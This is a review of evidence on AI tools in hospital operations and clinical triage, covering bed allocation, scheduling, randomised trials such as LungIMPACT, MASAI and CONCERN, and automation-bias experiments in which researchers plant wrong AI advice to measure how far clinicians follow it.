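*Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide "One Bed" Model* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 staff at a Shanghai hospital, on 11 wards that had shared their beds for about four years. The patients were mostly having short-stay surgery. Their own surgeons remained responsible for treatment, while the host ward's nurses looked after them. Staff thought that patients got beds sooner, but said that doctors' attention lagged behind when patients moved. Equipment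 and supplies did not always follow the patients either, and nurses filled the gaps with phone calls and manual work. Only three of the 25 were doctors, so the findings mainly reflect nurses' views. The scheme did not depend on AI, but hospitals that use software to fill beds faster would probably have the same problems.

*Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimisation model by Dai and Shi that weighs placing a patient on a non-primary ward against a longer wait in the emergency department. As a simplified illustration, suppose the hospital treats one wrong-ward placement as equal to six hours of waiting. A heart patient who would wait eight hours for a cardiology bed goes to a surgical ward now, while one who would wait four hours stays in the emergency department. If the hospital raises the figure to ten hours, both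 patients wait for a cardiology bed. Someone has to choose this figure, because a forecast can't provide it.

The optimiser also needs a good estimate of who will arrive next. *Combining machine learning and optimization for the operational patient-bed assignment problem* notes that existing bed-assignment models either ignore emergency patients or use past averages for them. A forecast like the one at UCLH could help provide that estimate.

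### Operating lists, rotas and waiting lists

An operating theatre has a fixed session length rather than a fixed number of beds. Suppose a surgeon has a 480-minute session and four operations that should take 110 minutes each, or 440 in total. If the prediction error for each operation has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the error for the total has a standard deviation of only 60 minutes, because some errors cancel out, and the session overruns about 25% of the time. A better model that reduced the standard deviation for each operation to 20 minutes would lower the risk of overrunning to about 16%. If the manager instead accepted the old risk and booked more work, the better model would free only about 13 minutes, too little for another operation. Better predictions would therefore reduce late finishes more readily than they would shorten the waiting list.

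Planned operations also create demand for intensive care beds. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model*, used the records of 38,656 planned operations at a large NHS trust to predict this demand before the day of surgery. The trust's existing estimates relied on subjective assessments of varying reliability. They tested the predictions retrospectively, so it is still unknown whether using them would reduce the number of patients whose operations are cancelled.

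Managers can use forecasts of patient numbers to decide how many nurses or doctors to schedule per shift. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in outpatient management*, simulated this for the outpatient clinics of a hospital in Shenzhen, China, with software that proposed both appointment times and staffing. The average simulated wait fell from 42 to 28 minutes. They did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, and they could not try the system in the hospital.

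Their forecasting test was also flawed because they divided two years of records at random into training and test data, so the model could learn from days on either side of the ones it had to predict. A hospital has no future data to use in its forecasts. King and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on dates after the training period. The 30 doctors surveyed in Shenzhen must have been guessing when they estimated that the system increased their daily consultations by 20%.

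Waiting-list software ranks patients for the next free slot. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score is already used this way. The ranking matters more when slots are short. A clinic with nine slots a week and ten new referrals, four of them high-risk, would have a backlog of 52 patients after a year. If it saw patients in order of referral, everyone would by then wait about six weeks. If it always took high-risk patients first, they would be seen within the week and the others would wait about ten weeks. As on a radiologist's list, the ranking shifts waiting from one group to another, and the low-risk group's wait keeps growing for as long as the shortage lasts. Adding points for time already spent on the list would limit this, but high-risk patients would wait somewhat longer.

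### Managers and the patients they don't see

Managers usually oversee these tools, whereas doctors and nurses oversee most alerts. A deputy clinical operations manager co-led the forecasting project at UCLH (UCLH, 2024), and in the Shanghai hospital the head nurse of each shared ward allocates its beds. These staff can depart from a forecast and often know things it leaves out, such as a broken lift or a stomach bug on a ward.

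Managers who act on bed forecasts rarely see the patients their decisions affect. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but the manager in the ten-patient example who holds a sixth bed sees only a count. To keep that bed free, the hospital might postpone a woman's hernia operation. If five patients are admitted that evening, the forecast of 4.8 is almost exactly right, nobody waits on a trolley, and the day looks like a success. If her hernia becomes an emergency three weeks later, the surgeon who treats her has no reason to connect it with the forecast. The hospital could find such cases only if it recorded whose care each decision postponed or moved, and then followed up those patients.

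### Missed appointments and double booking

Totals can hide unfairness between groups, for example in how clinics handle missed appointments. Clinics lose time when patients don't come, so some book two patients into one slot. Software that predicts no-shows can choose which patients share these slots.

A hypothetical clinic has 100 patients and 75 slots of 20 minutes, so 25 slots have to take two people. Half the patients live nearby and miss 10% of their appointments. The other half depend on an unreliable bus and miss 40%. The model predicts both rates correctly, and the software pairs the patients most likely to be absent, all of whom come from the second group. Both patients in a pair turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and one of them then waits 20 minutes. The table compares this with choosing the pairs at random, ignoring any delay to the next slot.

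| How the clinic chooses patients for shared slots | Average wait, living nearby (minutes) | Average wait, dependent on the bus (minutes) | Average wait, everyone who attends (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk of absence | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| At random | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The first method is more efficient, but all the extra waiting falls on the bus passengers who do turn up. Where transport, income and race are correlated, waits will differ by race even if the model never uses race as an input. The cost-based care programme score was unfair because it predicted the wrong thing, whereas here the prediction is right and the unfairness comes from how the clinic uses it. The unfairness may also grow if people who have waited for nothing are less likely to come next time and the clinic then retrains the model on their absences.

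A less accurate model weakens the case for double booking. A clinic that relied on Epic's no-show model, which did poorly in outside tests, would often book two patients into the same slot and have both arrive. The clinic could instead use the same prediction to telephone the patients at highest risk, arrange transport or offer them a time that fits the bus timetable. A mistaken prediction would then lead to an unnecessary phone call, and the patient would still have her own slot. A manager who looked only at the average wait would choose the first row of the table, so the clinic would need to compare waits between groups.

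## Randomised trials of AI prioritisation

The doubts about before-and-after studies apply less to randomised trials, because chance decides which patients, wards or days get the AI. With enough patients, wards or days, the groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody records, such as how tired the staff are. It still matters what the AI changed. In some trials it changed the order in which staff read images or how many people read them. In others it changed what a doctor knew or how a whole team responded.

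### Changing the reading order

LungIMPACT is the most direct test so far of how reordering a reading list affects patients. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024. A program called qXR checked every X-ray for 29 kinds of abnormality. On randomly chosen weekdays it also sent an alert to the reading list, so that staff could report a suspicious X-ray straight away. On the other days staff saw the same AI markings, but only when they reached the X-ray in the usual course of work. The trial therefore tests only the alert, and can't show whether AI is better than no AI, because staff had the AI markings on all days.

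| Median time from X-ray to | Days without alerts | Days with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan, where the report triggered one | 7 days | 6 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis (558 patients) | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference is larger than chance would readily explain. Cancer stage at diagnosis was also similar between the groups. The median time to any CT scan was 53 days in both groups, longer than the time to diagnosis because most of the 13,347 scans were unrelated to the X-ray.

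The 13 hours saved in reporting are about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis, and they could easily be lost at the next step. If a patient has an X-ray at 10 a.m. on Monday, a report that takes 34 hours arrives at 8 p.m. on Tuesday, and one that takes 47 hours arrives at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The staff who book CT scans would deal with either report on Wednesday morning, and the next free slot may be a week away in both cases. Even an instant report would save only about two days if nothing else changed.

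England's lung cancer pathway asks hospitals to perform a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. According to the trial's registration entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time to* (2023), staff might ask patients on alert days to wait while they checked the result, and could then send them for a CT that day. This rarely happened. Hospitals performed 88 same-day scans on days with alerts and 84 on days without. Within 72 hours, they performed 241 and 236 scans respectively. In UCLH's announcement (2026), principal investigator Nick Woznitza said "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", meaning telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting.

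An earlier and much smaller trial, radioX, changed those later steps too. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) tested immediate reporting by radiographers, without AI. Patients with suspicious X-rays could go directly to a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 with routine reporting. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a reduction of a month probably came more from the immediate CT than from the immediate report.

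The LungIMPACT result, which Woznitza and colleagues describe as conclusive, is nearly so for the time to CT but less so for the time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the time to CT runs from 7% shorter to 2% longer. For the time to diagnosis, it runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or from about eight days less to seven days more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a saving of ten days, but reporting results 13 hours faster was unlikely to save that much time.

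The medians may also fail to reflect a small benefit. Among patients who had a CT within 14 days, the median wait was eight days for both alert days and other days. But a patient whose scan moves from day 20 to day 12 joins these patients without shortening their median wait. In the published counts, 3.4% of patients from alert days and 3.0% from other days had a CT within 14 days, a difference of about four per 1,000. This comparison was unplanned, and diagnosis times and cancer stages show no matching gain, so it needs a proper analysis before anyone relies on it.

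The 13-hour figure, however, may be an overestimate. X-rays from different days can share a reading list, and many wait more than a day, so a flagged X-ray from Tuesday can be read before an unflagged one from Monday, as the queueing models predict. If Monday had no alerts, that delay makes the comparison group look slower than it would have been in a hospital without prioritisation.

In the trial, readers and the AI disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 of the 28,261 disagreements and found nothing to act on in 21,511. The paper's headline figure is 6,750 actionable disagreements, but the reviewers' categories add up to 4,994, so the figure appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

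For 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human reader reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. The AI's mark could refer to any finding, such as an enlarged heart, so it may not have detected the cancer in all 53 patients, and the researchers knew of only a few definite reading errors. For another 22 patients, the human reader reported an abnormality and the AI did not. Their median wait was 50 days, so the reader's judgement probably spared some of them a much longer wait.

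### Changing the number of readers

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with standard double reading among 105,934 women randomised in 2021 and 2022. In an earlier report from the trial, the AI group had 44% fewer readings. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly nine in ten women in that group had a single reader.

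When a mammogram needs one reader instead of two, the second radiologist's time is freed immediately, and this saving does not depend on a CT slot or a clinic appointment. But the single reader may miss a cancer the other would have caught. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

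| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether screening with far fewer readings is acceptably close to the standard method. The first row is therefore not proof that AI prevents 12% of interval cancers. Before a non-inferiority trial starts, researchers set a margin, the largest worsening they are willing to tolerate, and the new method passes only if the data rule out anything worse. The margin in MASAI was 20%, which at the comparison group's rate would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

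The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the criterion for non-inferiority. Showing superiority would have required the whole interval to be below 1. The table compares MASAI with two invented trials that have the same ratio.

| Trial | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion with a 20% margin |
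|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 | Non-inferior, superiority not shown |
| Invented, much larger | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.97 | Non-inferior and superior |
| Invented, smaller | 0.88 | 0.60 to 1.29 | Inconclusive |

The 12% reduction in MASAI corresponds to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group, against 93 in the control group. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

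Passing also depends on the choice of a 20% margin, and statistics can't determine whether that margin was right. A health service short of radiologists might tolerate a larger increase than the women it screens would.

The evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but the rise comes mainly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76, alongside 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional 76 would have been found later, perhaps at a more advanced stage. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would have been unnecessary. Such unnecessary treatment is less of a concern because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI both set the number of readers and helped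 them find cancers, so the trial can't show how much each function contributed.

### Giving doctors a score and nothing else

The MARS-ED trial, at a university hospital in Maastricht in the Netherlands, tested RISKINDEX, software that uses age, sex and at least four routine blood results to estimate an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. The trial did not change the patient's place in the queue or the staff's duties. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The doctor first completed the assessment and answered several questions, including whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. In the intervention group, a researcher then showed the doctor the score, together with the average risk for patients of the same age and sex, and asked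 whether the doctor wanted to change the treatment plan.

Doctors saw the score for 644 of the 1,303 patients and changed one plan because of it, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026). Admissions, intensive care use and length of stay were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each. The score was still a better predictor than the doctors, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for their answers to the questions. Established scores, including NEWS, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.75.

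The score was higher than doctors expected for 26.6% of patients, or about 170 people, and lower for 24.6%. But a doctor who learns that an 85-year-old with advanced cancer is more likely to die this month than she had thought still has no particular drug or test to order. The timing probably mattered too, because the score appeared after doctors had already made the decisions it could have influenced. Designers sometimes show advice after a first judgement to guard against automation bias, and in Maastricht the advice had almost no influence. A trial that showed the score to some doctors as soon as the blood results came back, and to others after they had made a plan, could separate the two explanations.

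This was a pilot at one hospital, with too few patients to detect a modest effect on deaths. It gives stronger evidence that plans rarely changed. With one change in 644, the true share of changed plans is unlikely to be above about 0.9%.

An older trial on hospital wards had a similar outcome. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, describes a 2013 report on 19,116 patients at one US hospital, where software sent real-time alerts to the nurse manager. The alerts identified patients who were likely to die or go to intensive care, but neither outcome became less common. The software and hospital setting are long out of date, but accurate alerts with no planned response are still a problem.

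### Changing how a team responds

CONCERN, the ward warning system built on nurses' records, produced a very different result. A worried nurse checks vital signs more often, adds comments and may withhold a medicine, and the software combines records of these actions into a score. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes a plan to randomise 86 wards at four hospitals in New York and Massachusetts. On the intervention wards, doctors and nurses saw a colour beside each name in their patient list. The developers set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be red, meaning already deteriorating, and 20–25% yellow, meaning at increased risk but not yet showing active signs of deterioration. Staff on the comparison wards saw no colours.

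The results cover 60,893 hospital stays. In a summary for other physicians, Liu reports that the rate of death in hospital was 36% lower on the wards with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent (9% to 43%). Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that stays were more than half a day shorter and that the risk of sepsis fell by 7.5%.

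The researchers had hoped to reduce unplanned moves to intensive care, but these increased. There were also fewer deaths, which suggests that staff responded to the colours by moving some patients while treatment could still help. The benefit may therefore depend on free intensive care beds. Liu advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they install such a system, and a hospital that can't might see a smaller effect.

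A fall of 36% is more than twice the 16% that Kaiser achieved with specially trained nurses checking every alert, which is a reason to wait for a second trial. The 36% is a fall in the rate of death per day in hospital, so it doesn't mean 36% fewer deaths per admission. The trial also randomised wards rather than patients. With about 43 wards in each group, as the plan implies, one group could have frailer patients by chance, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that.

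When a stroke is caused by a clot blocking a large artery in the brain, a specialist can remove the clot through a tube, usually inserted at the groin, in an operation called a thrombectomy. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested software that looks for such a clot on a CT scan and usually returns a result in under five minutes. The software alerts the whole stroke team on their phones, and they can view the scan and message each other in the same app.

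Four hospitals in the Houston area took part in 2021 and early 2022. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals started at different times, as Kaiser's did, but in random order, except that the academic hospital went last to give its many trainees time to prepare. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the operation fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment, the reduction was 11.2 minutes. Treatment with clot-dissolving drugs, which can start without the thrombectomy team, was not significantly faster.

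The trial had four hospitals, and they used the software for most of the later months, so a general improvement in stroke care could still explain part of the gain. However, the estimate hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for time. A bigger problem is that the hospitals got the alert and the messaging together, so a group chat without AI might have saved some of the same minutes. The trial also included only patients who had the operation, so it doesn't show how often false alarms interrupted the team.

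Mortality fell from 31% (44 of 140 patients) to 13% (13 of 103), a larger drop than an 11-minute time saving can plausibly explain. By the estimate that the FDA's queueing researchers used, saving 11 minutes would reduce disability in about 3% of patients. Patients treated after the switch had slightly less brain damage on their first scan, and fewer had clots in the internal carotid or basilar arteries, two of the most dangerous places for a clot. The researchers found no difference in how many patients regained their independence.

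Later publications mostly report time savings too, but they use weaker designs. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, describes a before-and-after study of 262 patients in which times fell by 15 minutes at a main stroke centre and by 37 minutes for transfers from outlying hospitals after the same software was introduced. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, among 222 patients at another centre. Its data end in July 2022, so they provide little evidence about current practice, and one member of the team works for the company that makes the software.

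### An Istanbul study with doubtful randomisation

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared Infermedica, an AI program that assesses symptoms, with two conventional five-level triage systems, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The study took place in a crowded public hospital in Istanbul. Each group had 6,000 adults, all from 23 days in October and November 2024.

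| | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor (minutes) | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Average satisfaction (out of 10) | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Patients classed as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

After adjustment, the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester Triage System. If the software caused this difference, the result would be among the most important in emergency medicine.

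The last row of the table makes this very unlikely. Boğa used one definition of "poor risk" for all three groups: severely abnormal vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate treatment. Random allocation of 18,000 patients would almost never put twice as many gravely ill people in one group as in another. If the Manchester patients were sicker on arrival, more of them would have died under any triage system. If the triage system affected the classification, the classes are not evidence that the groups were comparable. The study also excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, so it is unclear why so many were in this class.

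The paper describes the allocation as random, but at least some of the selection seems to have taken place after the visits. The study excluded patients who returned during the 23 days and patients who were later transferred elsewhere, and staff could not have known either when a patient first arrived. An ethics committee approved the work in June 2025, seven months after the last visit, as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard triage was a three-colour system, which was not one of the three systems compared. Boğa also calls the design observational and cautions against inferring cause and effect.

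The outcome measures also have problems. Two physicians looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, but the paper reports 57 errors among 6,000 Infermedica patients and 162 among 6,000 Manchester patients, with a p-value below 0.001. At those rates, 300 charts per group would contain about three errors for Infermedica and eight for Manchester, a difference that chance could easily produce. The definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the department, presumably through a drafting mistake. In the satisfaction survey, nobody in the Infermedica group gave a score below 8 and nobody in the Manchester group gave one above 8, which is hard to believe of thousands of emergency patients. Reviewers who pool randomised trials of AI triage should leave this one out unless someone can resolve these problems from the original records.

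### Accuracy or action

The five remaining trials can be compared by what the AI changed and what had to follow before anyone benefited.

| Trial | What the AI changed | What had to follow | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LungIMPACT | Reading order | Earlier CT scans and clinic appointments | Reports 13 hours faster, no clear change in time to diagnosis |
| MASAI | Number of readers | Nothing more, for the saving in work | 44% fewer readings, interval cancers non-inferior |
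| MARS-ED | Information, after a plan | A doctor revising the plan | One plan changed in 644 |
| CONCERN | What the whole ward team saw | Closer attention and earlier treatment | Lower death rate, more moves to intensive care |
| Stroke alerts | Who heard about a clot, and when | The team assembling sooner | Operation started 11 minutes earlier |

The AI's accuracy does not predict which trials succeeded. RISKINDEX forecast deaths better than doctors and established scores did, but it changed almost nothing. In earlier tests, CONCERN was only about as accurate as the Modified Early Warning Score, an older points system, although it gave its warning 42 hours sooner. In LungIMPACT, the AI found some abnormality on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients with lung cancer (90%). A perfect program would also have flagged the other 55, but they would still have waited for the same CT slots as everyone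 else.

The steps that had to follow the AI's output explain the pattern better. In MASAI the saving was immediate, and the stroke team already had a procedure to start. LungIMPACT relied on CT scanners and clinics whose capacity had not changed, and doctors in Maastricht had no agreed response to a high score.

Accuracy still matters, most of all in MASAI, where removing the second reader would have been dangerous if the software had given low scores to many women with cancer. A stroke team would also soon stop responding to alerts if most were false. Once a model is accurate enough for people to act on safely, improving how they respond to its output may be more valuable than making it more accurate.

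The trials also differ in many ways besides what the AI changed, and five are too few to show which differences explain their results. LungIMPACT looks like a failure and the stroke trial a success partly because they measured different things. A saving of 11 minutes would make no difference to a lung cancer diagnosis, and 13 hours would be an enormous saving in stroke care. If the stroke trial's main outcome had been recovery, it would probably have had no clear result either.

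Hospitals often change the software and the response together, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. Woznitza and colleagues cite an English trust where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after it introduced AI, but the trust had also redesigned much of the pathway. A factorial trial, which randomises two changes independently, could separate their effects. Some wards would use an older points score and others an AI score, and half of each group would also get a nurse to see every flagged patient within 30 minutes. If patients did equally well with either score once the nurse was there, the hospital should spend its money on nurses rather than on the AI score.

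## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

The software in the randomised trials was right most of the time, so the trial results combine the help from correct advice with the harm from errors. To measure how often clinicians catch errors, researchers need many examples, so they usually plant them. Clinicians judge a series of written cases or images, some with correct advice and some with advice the researchers know is wrong, and the researchers measure how far the clinicians' accuracy drops.

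How much wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy depends on the comparison. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 30 points compared with correct advice, but by 15 compared with no advice. Only the 15-point drop is harm that the hospital would have avoided by not installing the software. Some of the best-known experiments have no group working without advice, so that drop can't be calculated from their results.

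Researchers also differ in what they count as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, counted a trainee's answer only if it matched the software's wrong suggestion. This definition leaves out unrelated mistakes but still includes some that the trainee would have made without the software.

### Mammograms, chest X-rays and explanations

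Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from clearly benign to highly suspicious. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

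| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gaps overstate the harm because the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. Some wrong ratings may also have mattered little to patients, since the two lowest categories both mean benign. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice because the system was simulated.

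In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which makes it hard to get enough oxygen. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. They did two cases without AI as a baseline, three with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were X-rays marked up to show what the model had relied on.

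| Advice | Change from the 73.0% baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have exposed the bias, but clinicians who saw the explanations did only 2.3 points better than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Explanations may help slightly, but they did not come close to cancelling the harm.

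The figures for advice given without explanations suggest a rough break-even point. If ordinary advice adds 2.9 points and biased advice takes away 11.3, clinicians would do worse with the software than alone if the advice was biased in more than about one case in five. This estimate treats all wrong diagnoses as equally serious, although hospitals would not.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study from 2021, asked general practitioners to diagnose skin lesions alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7. Because the doctors had already given their own diagnoses, many of them must have abandoned a correct one. More recently, radiologists in a Milan experiment followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's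 *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### Following a false flag, or missing what the software missed

A clinician makes an error of commission by acting on the software's false alarm, and an error of omission by overlooking a sick patient whom the software failed to flag. Omissions are especially worrying where AI sets priorities, because staff have little reason to recheck a patient near the bottom of the list.

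In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged the images without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that outlined suspicious areas. The program made the errors itself, but the team chose a set of 60 mammograms on which it often erred, including 14 cancers that it missed and 14 normal images that it flagged. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

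On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers found) to 39% with it (about five or six). On the normal images that the program wrongly flagged, however, readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The scores beside the flags may explain part of this. On one normal image, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI and only two did so with it, although the program flagged three areas. It scored those areas at only 35%, 35% and 10%, which a reader could take as reassurance. The order of the rounds could also have contributed. Every reader worked without AI first, and if they had simply become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen, as they did. Randomising the order would have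 dealt with this.

Eye-tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations per second on these images with AI and 0.47 without it, and that each fixation was slightly shorter with AI. They therefore spent about 10% less time looking steadily at anything, which seems too little to explain why sensitivity dropped by almost half. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the program had marked nothing there.

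False flags mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. When the software wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without AI. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Experts can examine what a false flag points to and reject it, which they can't do when a flag is missing.

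One possible remedy is for the software to leave the decision to clinicians when its prediction is uncertain. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same kind of respiratory cases. The clinicians decided whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. Where the model was wrong, they made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. Another group saw a message that the model was leaving the decision to them. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

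Withholding the wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had not used AI at work before. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was unlikely. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no hospital could do. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will still show some wrong predictions with confidence.

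### Six written cases and a language model

An LLM can justify its answer in fluent prose, which may make an error more persuasive than a wrong number or outline. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

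In a randomised trial, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but serious, and of a kind that trained doctors should be able to identify.

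Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded the answers. Under the trial's plan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participating physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top choice and for up to three next steps. A physician who accepted a wrong recommendation could therefore lose points on several parts of an answer.

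| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably much larger than 14 points, because the second group's average includes three cases with unaltered advice. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the first group did, they lost about 28 points on the three cases with wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the physicians who used it lost around 40 points on the cases with wrong advice. These estimates are rough, since a physician who spotted one error might have stopped trusting correct advice in the other cases.

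The adjusted differences are also larger than the unadjusted ones, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points. Statistical adjustment can legitimately increase a difference, but with 22 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4o is several generations old, but its age matters less here than in a test of accuracy because the researchers supplied the errors. A newer model would make fewer and different mistakes, which might lead doctors to trust it more.

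Physicians could still be misled by flawed AI advice after 20 hours of training. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. There was also no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

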